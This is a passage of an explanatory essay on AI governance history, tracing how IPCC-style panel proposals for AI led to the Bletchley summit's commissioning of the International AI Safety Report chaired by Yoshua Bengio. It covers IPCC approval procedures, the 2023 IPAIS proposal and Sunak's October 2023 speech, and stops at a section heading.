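# How the Bletchley summit produced the international scientific report on AI risks instead of an IPCC-style panel

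## The climate panel as a model, and the first attempt to copy it for AI

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what the most advanced AI systems can do and what risks they carry. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The British government commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On 26 October, a week before the summit agreed on the report, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had proposed what sounded like a larger plan, a global expert panel on AI inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC is the UN body whose member governments commission and approve assessments of climate science. On 2 November the countries at the summit agreed to support a report instead. To explain this change, this section starts with the IPCC itself, because people who ask for "an IPCC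 for AI" can mean quite different things.

### How the IPCC makes a report

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, whose delegates make the major decisions in plenary sessions and elect a Bureau to guide the scientific work. Hundreds of scientists write the reports as volunteers. They assess how firmly published research supports a conclusion, using a defined vocabulary for degrees of certainty, and do no new research for the panel. The IPCC (2024) calls the result "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive", meaning that a report can set out the probable consequences of different choices but can't tell governments which one to make.

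The panel's membership of 195 countries is hard to change. The United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving, but according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the announcement, every country in the UN or the WMO is eligible to take part and there is no formal procedure for withdrawal. A government that no longer wants to take part stops attending, as the US government did in 2025.

According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, work on a report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether to go ahead, and settle the scope, schedule and budget. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate authors, and the Bureau chooses from the nominees. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review. They revise it, draft a short summary for policymakers, and send both to experts and governments at the same time.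 Every chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have taken account of all the comments. The IPCC publishes the comments and replies once the report is finished. Governments then receive a final draft and comment on the summary once more.

The IPCC plenary then endorses each text at one of three levels. "Acceptance" applies to the long chapters, and means that delegates regard the text as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through it in detail. "Adoption" goes section by section, and applies to the full text of the Synthesis Report, which draws a whole cycle together. "Approval" goes line by line, and applies to the summary for policymakers. Delegates therefore negotiate every sentence of the summary, which is the part most people outside the field will see, but not the wording of the chapters.

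De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the panel's approval sessions, based partly on observation of them between 2014 and 2022. A session usually lasts a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, and the report's authors sit on a podium. When a delegate objects to a sentence, the authors defend it or suggest another wording. If a few countries are still unhappy, they may form a "huddle" at the back of the room. A wider dispute goes to a "contact group", which is chaired jointly by a developed and a developing country and can run for days. If nothing works, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or the governments can agree to delete the sentence. Silence counts as consent. Delegates can't really change a sentence over the authors' objections without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism, but the authors are under strong pressure to settle.

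### What approval buys and what it costs

All this effort helps get governments to accept the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that the world's governments had approved its latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". Diplomats are therefore not supposed to reopen an approved finding when they negotiate over climate policy. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) credits IPCC assessments with providing the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement. Governments sometimes obstruct the process, but De Pryck finds that most of the delegates' comments make the summary clearer and that some make overly theoretical statements more concrete.

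Approval makes it awkward, but not impossible, for a government to dispute the science later. After the governments approved a 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States asked for a note in the meeting's report that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". At a UN climate conference soon afterwards, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the special report.

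Government approval has drawbacks for both the text and the schedule. The best-known fights over text came in the IPCC's fifth assessment, when governments went through the summary of the volume on cutting emissions. They clashed over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both bore on the talks that led to the Paris Agreement, and several governments wanted them left out. Some of the authors complained afterwards that the summary for policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers. Authors do have some leverage: the philosopher John Broome, who was one of them, recalls that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from that cycle's Synthesis Report, but became much more cooperative once the authors threatened to resign. De Pryck thinks authors may also leave things out of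 their drafts because they expect a government to object, but nobody can measure how much is lost this way.

An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Most of that time goes on scoping, drafting and repeated review. Velasco and colleagues list line-by-line approval among the things that slow the IPCC down, but the approval session takes a week, or two when it is held online. A body that dropped approval and kept everything else would still be slow.

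Governments can also delay the work without changing the text, because they control the schedule and the money. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree when the next set of reports should appear. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting reports that some countries want all three main reports out before a UN review of climate action in 2028, while others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want some of them to come later. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) says the impasse had lasted nearly three years. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed a budget for 2027 in early December but put off the timeline again. The impasse shows how government membership can slow a panel down, but it can't explain anything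 that happened at Bletchley, because the first of the six failed meetings took place in 2024.

### Four things "an IPCC for AI" can mean

Someone who wants an IPCC for AI may want a standing body with a staff, governments as its members, and government approval of the text of its reports. Or they may only want somebody to review the research regularly and summarize what it shows. The IPCC has all four features, so it is easy to assume that they have to go together.

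Other international scientific bodies have some of the IPCC's features without the others. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, founded in 1955, is a standing body of 31 member states. Its experts assess the evidence on radiation and report to the General Assembly, and had been doing so for more than three decades before the IPCC introduced line-by-line approval. Governments founded the equivalent panel for biodiversity in 2012. Its members approve its summaries, but usually in less detail than the IPCC's, according to Pouget and colleagues. The UN Environment Programme's International Resource Panel produces some of its reports in under a year.

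The features also serve different purposes. Ministers learn where the science stands from regular synthesis, which a good team of scientists can produce without governments taking part. But synthesis alone does not explain the special standing of IPCC findings in diplomacy. De Pryck regards government endorsement, particularly approval of the summaries, as one of the main reasons policymakers treat the IPCC as legitimate. Anyone who invokes the IPCC's authority for a new body but omits government approval therefore needs to explain where that authority would come from.

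### The International Panel on AI

Canada and France made the first attempt to copy the climate panel for AI. On 7 June 2018, shortly before that year's G7 summit, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced that they wanted an "international study group" on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) says the group was to become "a global point of reference for understanding and sharing research results". By December it was called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence and had a mandate, which Trudeau and ministers from both countries presented at a G7 conference, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

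The plan was to model the panel on the IPCC, as Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* later reported, but its mandate fits that model less well than its name does. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would write "reports and assessments, at the request of its members", rather than on a regular cycle. It would bring together scientists, companies, civil society, international organisations and governments, and the mandate contains nothing about governments approving what the experts wrote. The panel was also supposed to "guide AI policy development", which sounds closer to giving advice than the IPCC allows itself to come. Of the four features, the plan clearly had only the standing body.

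The two governments planned to launch the panel, with a steering committee, a secretariat and working groups, at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, according to Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI*. That month a *Nature* editorial, *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), argued that the new group needed support and protection from undue influence. At Biarritz, the G7 leaders made a vaguer commitment, which Byrd (2020) quotes in *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, to "continue to explore ways" of sharing research results on AI and bringing international initiatives together. These purposes come almost word for word from the Canadian mandate, but the commitment doesn't mention a panel. Byrd also records that Trudeau and Macron established a "Global Partnership" on AI on 26 August, so they had apparently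 dropped the word "panel" by then.

The United States was the only G7 country holding out. *US Joins International AI Panel*, a May 2020 Associated Press story carried by Manufacturing Business Technology, reports the Trump administration's argument that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation. The administration agreed to join after a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said the Americans had pushed hard to establish that the group "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". He also presented the partnership as a counterweight to China, and did so again in Bloomberg's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, while conceding that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements.

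According to the reports, the US administration objected to regulation and standard-setting, and joined once it had assurances on both. The reports contain no American objection to scientists summarising research or to governments approving a text, and the 2018 mandate included no approval procedure. They therefore don't establish that Washington stopped the first IPCC for AI. American pressure may have contributed to the change of name, since the talks seem to have begun around the middle of 2019, but that is a guess based on the timing.

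Sources disagree on when the partnership began. Pouget and colleagues put its launch in 2018, the year of the Canadian-French announcement. The Associated Press reported that it launched in May 2020, after an online meeting of ministers. The founding members issued their statement on 15 June 2020, which is the best date for the body as it came to exist. The UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists fourteen countries, including Britain but not China, and the European Union.

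By this point little of the climate model was left. The partnership was a standing body of member governments, with ministers on its ruling council, a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in Paris, and centres of expertise in Paris and Montréal. But its founders wanted it to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" by supporting new research and practical projects, whereas the IPCC only assesses research done by others. They gave it four themes: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Their statement provides for neither a regular assessment of the science nor government approval of a text. Bengio, its most prominent recruit, co-chaired the group on responsible AI. Both the future chair of the Bletchley report and the government that commissioned it had already taken part in one attempt at an international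 body of AI experts.

None of the four themes singled out the most powerful systems. Pouget and colleagues trace the demand for a separate effort on these systems to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 the British government called them "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions instead of doing one job. The term leaves out much AI that already affects people's lives, such as facial recognition and video recommendation algorithms. Because it refers only to the most capable models, the ones it covers change as developers build better ones. An assessment that took six years to write would cover models that had stopped being among the most capable long before it was published.

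## Proposals from outside government in 2023

Canada and France had started the first attempt to create an IPCC-style panel for AI. In 2023 academics revived the idea, followed by leaders of AI companies. Their proposals differed considerably on how involved governments should be.

### Academic proposals

In May 2023 Joseph Bak-Coleman, Zeynep Tufekci and other researchers argued in *Nature* for an intergovernmental panel on information technology. The Berkman Klein Center's *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms of digital tech* (2023) quotes their description of a panel "representing the interests of UN member states", which would make its membership, at least, similar to the IPCC's. They wanted it to cover search engines, online banking and social media as well as language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Maas and Villalobos's *International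 AI Institutions* (2023), a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, they noted that people who study digital technology often can't get the data they need, whereas climate scientists have rich data and understand the basic mechanisms. Bak-Coleman's group hoped that a panel would have the leverage to persuade companies to share their data.

Geoff Mulgan and Divya Siddarth proposed a Global AI Observatory in the magazine *Noema*. Its staff would keep a database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems, and publish an annual report with forecasts. They might also draft model laws for governments to adapt, which would go further towards giving advice than the IPCC does. Mulgan and Siddarth thought the observatory would have to work far faster than the IPCC. They wanted it to cooperate closely with governments but leave the main work to scientists. They expected some of its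 legitimacy to come from the support of governments and the endorsement of scientists, but much of it to come from the quality of its work. This could give a panel authority even if governments don't approve its reports, although a new panel would not yet have any work to be judged by.

In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) described four possible institutions, one of them an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI. Its eleven authors included Bengio, three employees of Google DeepMind and one of OpenAI. They weren't sure the commission would have enough to assess, because there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas a recent IPCC assessment had drawn on 14,000 scientific papers. They suggested that the commission might also organise conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more research.

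The proposal also called for a "clear buffer" between the experts and policymakers, who have national interests to protect. A footnote lists line-by-line approval as an option for the commission if legitimacy were the main concern. Another gives a reason for caution about letting governments nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC: AI has no robust discipline like climate science to limit political influence. Decades of published evidence make it hard for a delegate to soften a sentence about warming. A delegate who wanted to soften a sentence about AI causing human extinction would have met much less resistance, because experts disagreed about whether it could.

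Ho and colleagues thought the aim of the commission they proposed was worthwhile in most circumstances, but they feared that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build a consensus. They added that the pace of change might call for "less institutionalized and politically authoritative scientific advisory panels". That description fits what the Bletchley summit produced four months later, with Bengio, one of the paper's eleven authors, as chair. The paper does not show who wrote the passage, so it would be a stretch to call it Bengio's plan, but the paper did put a lighter alternative to the IPCC in print well before the summit.

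Maas and Villalobos cite another argument for starting small, from the AI governance researcher Huw Roberts. Governments set up the IPCC after almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments, and Roberts thought AI governance was too immature to support a similar body. If Roberts is right, it makes sense to begin with an assessment and create a panel once there are agreed findings for it to maintain.

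### The Suleyman-Schmidt article

In August 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection AI, and Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, published *The AI power paradox* (2023) in *Foreign Affairs*. They wanted three new international regimes for AI, the first of which was a scientific body like the IPCC to establish basic facts. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) calls this body an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence, to be convened by the United Nations. Suleyman proposed a more powerful panel in a PBS television interview, *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023). Unlike the IPCC, it would have access to all the largest laboratories, "probe them and test them, audit them", and look at the data they used for training.

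Suleyman's next proposal was more modest and no longer mentioned the UN or auditing. On 19 October, about two weeks before the summit, he and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) in the *Financial Times*. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) as a practical outcome of the summit.

They argued that lawmakers were under pressure to regulate something they didn't understand. The panel would tell lawmakers which models existed, what those models could do, what risks they posed and how they might develop over the next three years. It would also track who was using which systems and where, and what the latest research suggested about the future. This is a wider job than summarising journal articles, since much of the information would have to come from companies.

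Suleyman and Schmidt did not want the panel to do primary research or propose policies. They argued that a body with a more active role inevitably acquires conflicts of interest. A panel that recommends a policy, for example, has a reason to interpret later evidence in that policy's favour. The panel could still "keep tabs on" policies that others had suggested. Suleyman and Schmidt also expected the panel to be cheap to run because its role was narrow.

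Computer scientists and researchers would staff and lead the proposed body, "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Suleyman and Schmidt presented this as the way the IPCC works. Scientists do draft the IPCC's reports, but governments control much of the rest of the process. Diplomats might well find an IPCC run entirely by its scientists easier to ignore.

Companies did much of the most advanced work on AI, and the two authors wanted them to report to the panel before any law required it. They hoped a trusted body would create expectations about what companies should disclose, even in a competitive market. Where companies refused full access, the panel would gather whatever was public. The article proposed no penalty for companies that did not report.

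### The IPAIS proposal

A longer outline, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), followed on 27 October, the day after Sunak proposed a global expert panel. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published it. Its seven authors were Suleyman; Schmidt; Bremmer; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president; Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation; Philip Zelikow, a historian and former American diplomat; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Given the dates, the article of 19 October is more likely than this outline to have influenced Sunak's speech, unless officials had seen a draft of the outline.

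The seven authors gave seven design principles. Several repeat points from the article: the panel should include experts from around the world, keep its analysis independent of opinion and commercial bias, and have no regulatory or policymaking authority. The authors limited the panel to safety and security and left other AI questions to other bodies. They also wanted stable funding that would let the panel reach its own conclusions.

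The principle they labelled "impartial" says that the panel should respect and protect companies' intellectual property, so that "all major actors feel comfortable sharing information" in detail. This differs from the usual meaning of the word, which is not favouring any company or country. The practical reason is that a company won't hand over details of an unreleased model if its rivals will read them in the next report. But the rule makes impartiality depend on the companies' comfort, and if the panel cannot publish its evidence, readers have to take some conclusions on trust, whereas the IPCC can point sceptics to the published literature.

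The article also allowed the panel to do slightly more than review other people's work. The panel would rely on agreed measures of AI progress where they existed and help produce them where they didn't. Helping to produce them could have been a large task in 2023, and it seems to conflict with the article's promise that the panel would stay out of primary research. The article left most research to a network of safety institutes and described the panel's work as purely fact-finding "initially", without explaining what might come later.

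They left most of the hard questions about an international body for further discussion: funding, international support, the governance structure and protection from political controversy. The outline names no funder and doesn't settle who would choose the scientists or whether countries would join as members. If companies paid for the panel, its independence from them would be in doubt, and if governments paid, they would probably want some say in how it was run. Sunak's government could endorse the principles, but they didn't explain how to set up the organisation.

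In the same week, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and another of its founders, called for the world to treat the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. He also wanted an international body resembling both the IPCC and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Unlike the IPCC, CERN runs experiments, and Ho and colleagues had assigned research and assessment to separate institutions. The same report describes the body's purpose as regulation, which neither the IPCC nor CERN does. Hassabis's support added weight to the idea of an IPCC for AI, but his comparison left open what governments would do in it.

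The more detailed designs compare with the IPCC's four features as follows.

| Design | Regular synthesis | Standing body | Governments as members | Governments approve the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Observatory, Mulgan and Siddarth | Yes, every year | Yes | Unclear, but close to governments | Not proposed |
| Commission on Frontier AI, Ho and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mentioned as an option |
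| Panel of August 2023, Eurasia Group | Yes | Yes | Suggested by its name and the UN's role | Not proposed |
| IPAIS, Suleyman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Not proposed, and hard to fit with the design |

The IPAIS proposal never discusses approval of the text. But it calls for "independence from political interference", and Suleyman and Schmidt wanted no diplomats in charge, which is hard to reconcile with an IPCC-style approval session. The proposal drew on the IPCC's reputation without including the procedure that, according to De Pryck, does much to sustain it. Government approval was therefore never part of IPAIS, and countries at Bletchley did not remove it by backing a report whose text they would not approve. They did, however, drop the standing body that IPAIS would have created.

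Pouget and colleagues later warned that a purely scientist-led process under the UN might dilute its reporting on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. Suleyman's move away from the UN between August and October might have avoided the dilution, but it did not address the lack of legitimacy.

### Companies and their assessor

Three of the seven authors had a direct interest in what such a panel might find. Suleyman and Amodei each ran a company whose models it would assess, and Schmidt had invested in both companies. Inflection AI (2023) named Schmidt among the lead investors in its $1.3 billion funding round that June, and Anthropic had listed Schmidt as a participant in its first round, which raised $124 million.

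Lewis (2023), in *AI hysteria is out of control*, an opinion piece for the online magazine *Spiked*, objected that the panel would move debate about AI out of public view and into "the private corridors of Big Tech and government agencies". The piece is not an ideal source for this criticism, since it also dismisses the IPCC as a device for shutting down argument about the climate and describes IPAIS as a regulator, which Suleyman and Schmidt had not proposed. But someone who thinks highly of the IPCC could still worry about AI companies designing their own assessor. AI companies had lobbied over regulation before. Global Relay's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel* cites a report in *Time* that OpenAI had persuaded European lawmakers not to class its general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which would have subjected them to tight legal requirements.

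Another complaint concerned the choice of subject. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, argued that the summit's focus on distant catastrophes benefited large technology companies by drawing attention away from harms they were already causing. According to Global Relay, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told a House of Lords committee that many of the safety risks under discussion were "hypothetical" and mattered less than regulating facial recognition. Neither was talking about IPAIS, but the complaint also applies to it, because its proposers limited it to safety and security, which they called the most urgent problem in AI governance. Many researchers without shares in an AI company agreed, so the choice of subject is weak evidence of self-interest.

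The proposers' main answer to the charge of conflicting interests was that the panel would make no policy, do no primary research, and have independent funding and a broad range of experts. In the August essay, Bremmer and Suleyman had also told governments to guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators, and had insisted that states keep a final veto over policy. After the summit, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) defended the companies' involvement on practical grounds in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, arguing that regulators could oversee AI properly only by working with the companies, because the technology was so complex and so few organisations were developing it.

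This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants to keep companies out altogether, because a panel without their cooperation would know less about the newest models than the people it was assessing. It is weaker on who controls the evidence. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that technology companies generate and control the data that scientists need to judge them, which is unusual among global scientific problems. Neither staying out of policy nor independent funding helps with that. The auditors Suleyman described in August could have gone into a laboratory and tested a model themselves. Under the October plan, a company could decline to answer a question, and the panel would have to rely on what that company had already published.

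## What the British government planned before the summit

The British government already had a plan for a panel when Suleyman and Schmidt proposed theirs on 19 October 2023, and reporters published details of the government's plan the same day. Suleyman and Schmidt's article therefore can't have given the government the idea, although they may have discussed it with officials beforehand, and Bremmer and Suleyman had suggested an IPCC for AI in August. In September, when the government announced its aims for the summit, it did not mention a panel.

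### The aims of September and early October

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The second was "a forward process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety", which was also meant to support the rules that countries and international bodies were drawing up. The other three concerned safety measures for companies, joint research, and ways of using safe AI for good. "Forward process" could have meant a scientific panel, a series of summits or regular meetings between officials. The government may have kept the phrase vague on purpose, because it was only starting formal talks with other countries that week.

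In September the government had not said how it would meet the first objective, getting countries to agree about the risks, though with hindsight a panel looks like the obvious way. Looking back in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh puts a more rigorous science of frontier risk first among the ambitions of the summits that began at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) mostly sets out what the summit would cover. It would concentrate on misuse, such as somebody using AI to help with a biological attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government thought existing international processes and national governments could deal better with misinformation, bias and mass automation.

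Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. On 3 October he said that the aim was not to create a single new institution, and about a week later the Guardian reported that a new organisation was unlikely. Both statements concerned the testing of AI models, not a panel to review the science, so neither is evidence that Britain had decided against a panel. The organisation in question was closer to the body Suleyman had described in August, which would have audited the laboratories itself.

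Clifford also seems to have cared most about testing. In *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* (2023), published by PoliticsHome days before the summit, Clifford argued that companies should not "mark their own homework" and that governments lacked the skills and infrastructure to check their work. Clifford wanted the summit to speed up the building of "international public sector capacity" for such checks, and did not mention a science panel. The article also helps to explain the hurry. Clifford cited a rumour that the models due in 2024 would involve 100 times as much investment as GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT, and wrote that nobody knew what those models would be able to do.

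### The plan that leaked on 19 October

The Financial Times reported on 19 October that Sunak planned an international advisory group loosely modelled on the IPCC. It would have a rotating cast of academics, would probably publish an annual report, and would be separate from the planned safety institute. *UK to launch international AI advisory group at Bletchley Park Summit* (Mondal, 2023), a shorter account, says the group would "mirror the structure" of the IPCC, which overstates the similarity. The rotating cast would resemble the IPCC's practice of picking new authors for each report, but the IPCC's structure rests on member governments, and neither account describes the advisory group as having any.

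*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports on some of the documents that Britain was circulating to invited countries, which Bloomberg had seen. They included a draft, dated 16 October, of the communiqué that Britain wanted countries to agree on at the summit. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The draft warned of AI's potential for catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional, and called on companies to be more open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities.

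Britain proposed the panel in a separate document that accompanied the draft communiqué. Academics from different countries would compile an annual "state of the science" report on AI safety, summarising existing research without producing new research. Each country at the summit would nominate its own experts. The extracts from the communiqué that Milligan and Deutsch published don't mention a panel, though the rest of the text may mention one in passing. If the communiqué did leave the panel out, a country could sign it without committing itself to the panel, and Britain could change its plans for the panel without renegotiating the communiqué.

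Like the IPCC's reports, the planned report would have reviewed research done by others. But it would have come out every year, too often to allow the IPCC's long rounds of drafting and review. A yearly schedule could still have allowed a short approval session, but neither the Financial Times nor Bloomberg reported any plan for governments to approve the text.

Britain also wanted follow-up meetings on AI every six months, according to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg. September's "forward process" may have meant these meetings, with the panel updating ministers or officials on the science at every second one. However, no document connects the two schedules in this way, and Britain may have planned them separately.

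### Sunak's speech of 26 October

Sunak presented the idea publicly at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that Britain would "push hard" for an international statement on the nature of the risks, but that AI was changing quickly and countries' shared understanding would have to change with it. He then recommended taking inspiration from the IPCC, "which was set up to reach an international scientific consensus". He promised to propose "a truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations attending the summit, "to publish a State of AI Science report".

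In these two sentences, the panel publishes the report itself rather than advising someone else who writes it. Its members would be nominated, as IPCC authors are. The IPCC's Bureau chooses among the nominees, but Sunak did not say whether anyone would choose among the panel's nominees. If nobody did, each government could decide for itself who counted as an expert. In July, Ho and colleagues had urged caution about government nominations. Suleyman and Schmidt, who did not want political appointees running their panel, might also have objected.

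Sunak said that organisations could also nominate members, whereas Bloomberg had earlier reported that countries would make the nominations. He did not say which organisations he meant, and those attending the summit included AI companies and civil society groups. Taken literally, the offer would have allowed a company to nominate one of the people assessing its models, though Sunak may have had only international bodies in mind.

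"Truly global" also overstated the panel's reach. Bloomberg expected people from 28 nations at Bletchley, a small fraction of the IPCC's membership. Most of the world's governments were not coming, so they would have had nobody there to nominate panel members. But the invitation to China, which Sunak defended in the same speech, meant the panel could include experts from the country most likely to distrust a Western assessment of AI.

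In his speech, Sunak did not say how long the panel would last. The plan of 19 October had involved an annual report, but he spoke of "a" report. His remark about keeping up with changing risks suggests a series, since a single report would soon be out of date, but he did not commit to more than one. He also did not name a chair, a secretariat or a source of funds. He gave figures for other plans, including £100 million already invested in a taskforce on AI safety and £2.5 billion for quantum computers, but not for the panel.

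Sunak also did not say that governments would approve the text. He mentioned only the aim of scientific consensus, which scientists can reach without governments, although a listener who knew the IPCC well might have assumed that "inspiration" from it included approval. The summit therefore could not have removed government approval from his proposal. Of the other three features that people associate with the IPCC, Sunak clearly offered some kind of synthesis. He implied that there would be a body of some kind, without saying that it would be permanent, and he offered governments the right to nominate, which is less than membership.

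The safety institute got far more attention than the panel. Sunak announced that Britain would set it up, and described how it would examine and test new models and share its work with the world. Britain could set up the institute alone, but it needed other countries to agree to the panel. Both proposals suited the government's reluctance to regulate. Sunak asked how anyone could write laws "for something we don't yet fully understand", and a panel could improve understanding without committing any country to a law.

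### The discussion paper

The day before the speech, the government had released *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit that resembled what the panel was supposed to write. It reviews the evidence on what the most capable models could do in 2023, how they might improve and what risks they posed. It has more than 270 footnotes, mainly to other people's research. Its scope is wider than the summit's, with sections on bias, jobs and the quality of public information as well as misuse and loss of control.

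The paper shows how hard it was to summarise the science at that point. On biological weapons, it reports that models could give instructions for laboratory work, but that it was unclear whether they added anything to existing tools such as a web search, because studies had not controlled for this. On human-level AI, it cites surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a greater than 10% chance of its arrival by 2035, but adds that many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect it within twenty years. On loss of control, it says that "many experts" thought the likelihood very low and "many experts" were concerned that it could be permanent and catastrophic. This wording doesn't show how large either group was or which had the better evidence. The IPCC uses defined terms for degrees of certainty to avoid this sort of problem, but such terms could not have made up for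 the missing studies.

The paper was also less neutral than an IPCC report is supposed to be. When the UK government released it, it said the paper did not represent government policy. But the introduction says that the government believes more research is needed and that the paper "explains why". The subtitle of the original version, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), also mentioned the need for more research. The introduction calls a loss of trust in AI the "overarching risk", because it could deny people the technology's benefits, but gives no evidence for ranking it above the other risks. A panel of experts from different countries might well have wanted that sentence removed.

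Eight experts reviewed the paper, including Bengio, who was chairing the international report a week later. They only supplied comments, and the paper states that it does not represent their views. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, produced an annex on future risks. GO-Science (2023) drew on more than 50 experts between April and September and thanked them for contributing, "often with unreasonable deadlines". The British government had thus produced a long synthesis within months, without a standing body, other governments as members or anyone else's approval of the text. However, it could not alone produce a document that other countries would regard as theirs.

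The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023), published on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, came close to describing the international report that followed. It covers two dozen events with companies, academics and campaigners. Participants wanted a clearer picture of the risks, and because their views varied so much, the summary identifies "significant benefit in a synthesised assessment of the globally available evidence base". It adds that Britain "would be well placed to lead on this".

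That passage describes an assessment led by a national government and doesn't mention a panel. It shows that officials were thinking of the synthesis separately from the body that might produce it, and that they saw a leading role for Britain before the countries met. The evidence is limited, because the summary carries a warning that its statements do not reflect government policy, and a British-led assessment could still have involved an international panel.

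### Early reactions

Commentators disagreed about what Sunak had proposed. Best of AI's *Rishi Sunak lays out vision for new global AI safety bodies* (2023), a digest of Politico's story, calls it a "global AI research network" similar to the IPCC, although the IPCC does no research and Britain's own plan ruled research out. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* described the panel accurately but gave more space to critics of the summit's agenda. One critic, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, feared that a few firms with advanced AI would dictate the terms of the economy and said that such questions "aren't on the table at the summit". The discussion paper had touched on market concentration, so a scientific report could have addressed part of Neff's complaint even if the ministers at Bletchley did not.

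The Institute for Government, a British think tank, published the most ambitious reading of the proposal. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023) took it to be for a panel modelled on the IPCC. Gill wrote that Sunak's gamble would have paid off if, in three years, Britain was "at the forefront of an IPCC-style international network and secretariat". Sunak had not mentioned a secretariat in his speech, so Gill was assuming the panel would have one, as the IPCC does. Gill also doubted that Britain could lead for long when the United States, the European Union and China were all more important players, and noted that Sunak might have less than a year left in office. Both would be much bigger problems for a permanent body that depended on British leadership than for a single report.

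Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, published the commentary *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) on the day of the speech. It suggests that the new safety institute might one day be the precursor of an IPCC-like body, but does not discuss the panel. It describes such a body as "independent, international, expert-led" and advising governments on the pace and risks of AI, which also gives governments no formal role. Chatham House noted that critics thought the IPCC slow, and saw a general trade-off between including everyone and moving quickly.

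Few people seem to have expected much from the summit by then. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, confirmed her attendance only on the day of Sunak's speech. After the summit, Gill (2023) wrote in a second article, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, that what Sunak obtained, including a report and an international advisory panel, would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes" two weeks earlier.

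## What countries agreed at Bletchley, and the choice of Yoshua Bengio

Four texts from the summit bear on the report, and they don't quite match. The participating countries negotiated only one, the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November. The British government wrote the other three the next day: a chair's statement on the report, a chair's summary of the summit, and Sunak's closing speech. A host issues a chair's statement in its own name to record what the participants agreed, and nobody else signs it. Most of the evidence that countries agreed to a report therefore comes from Britain.

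### The four texts

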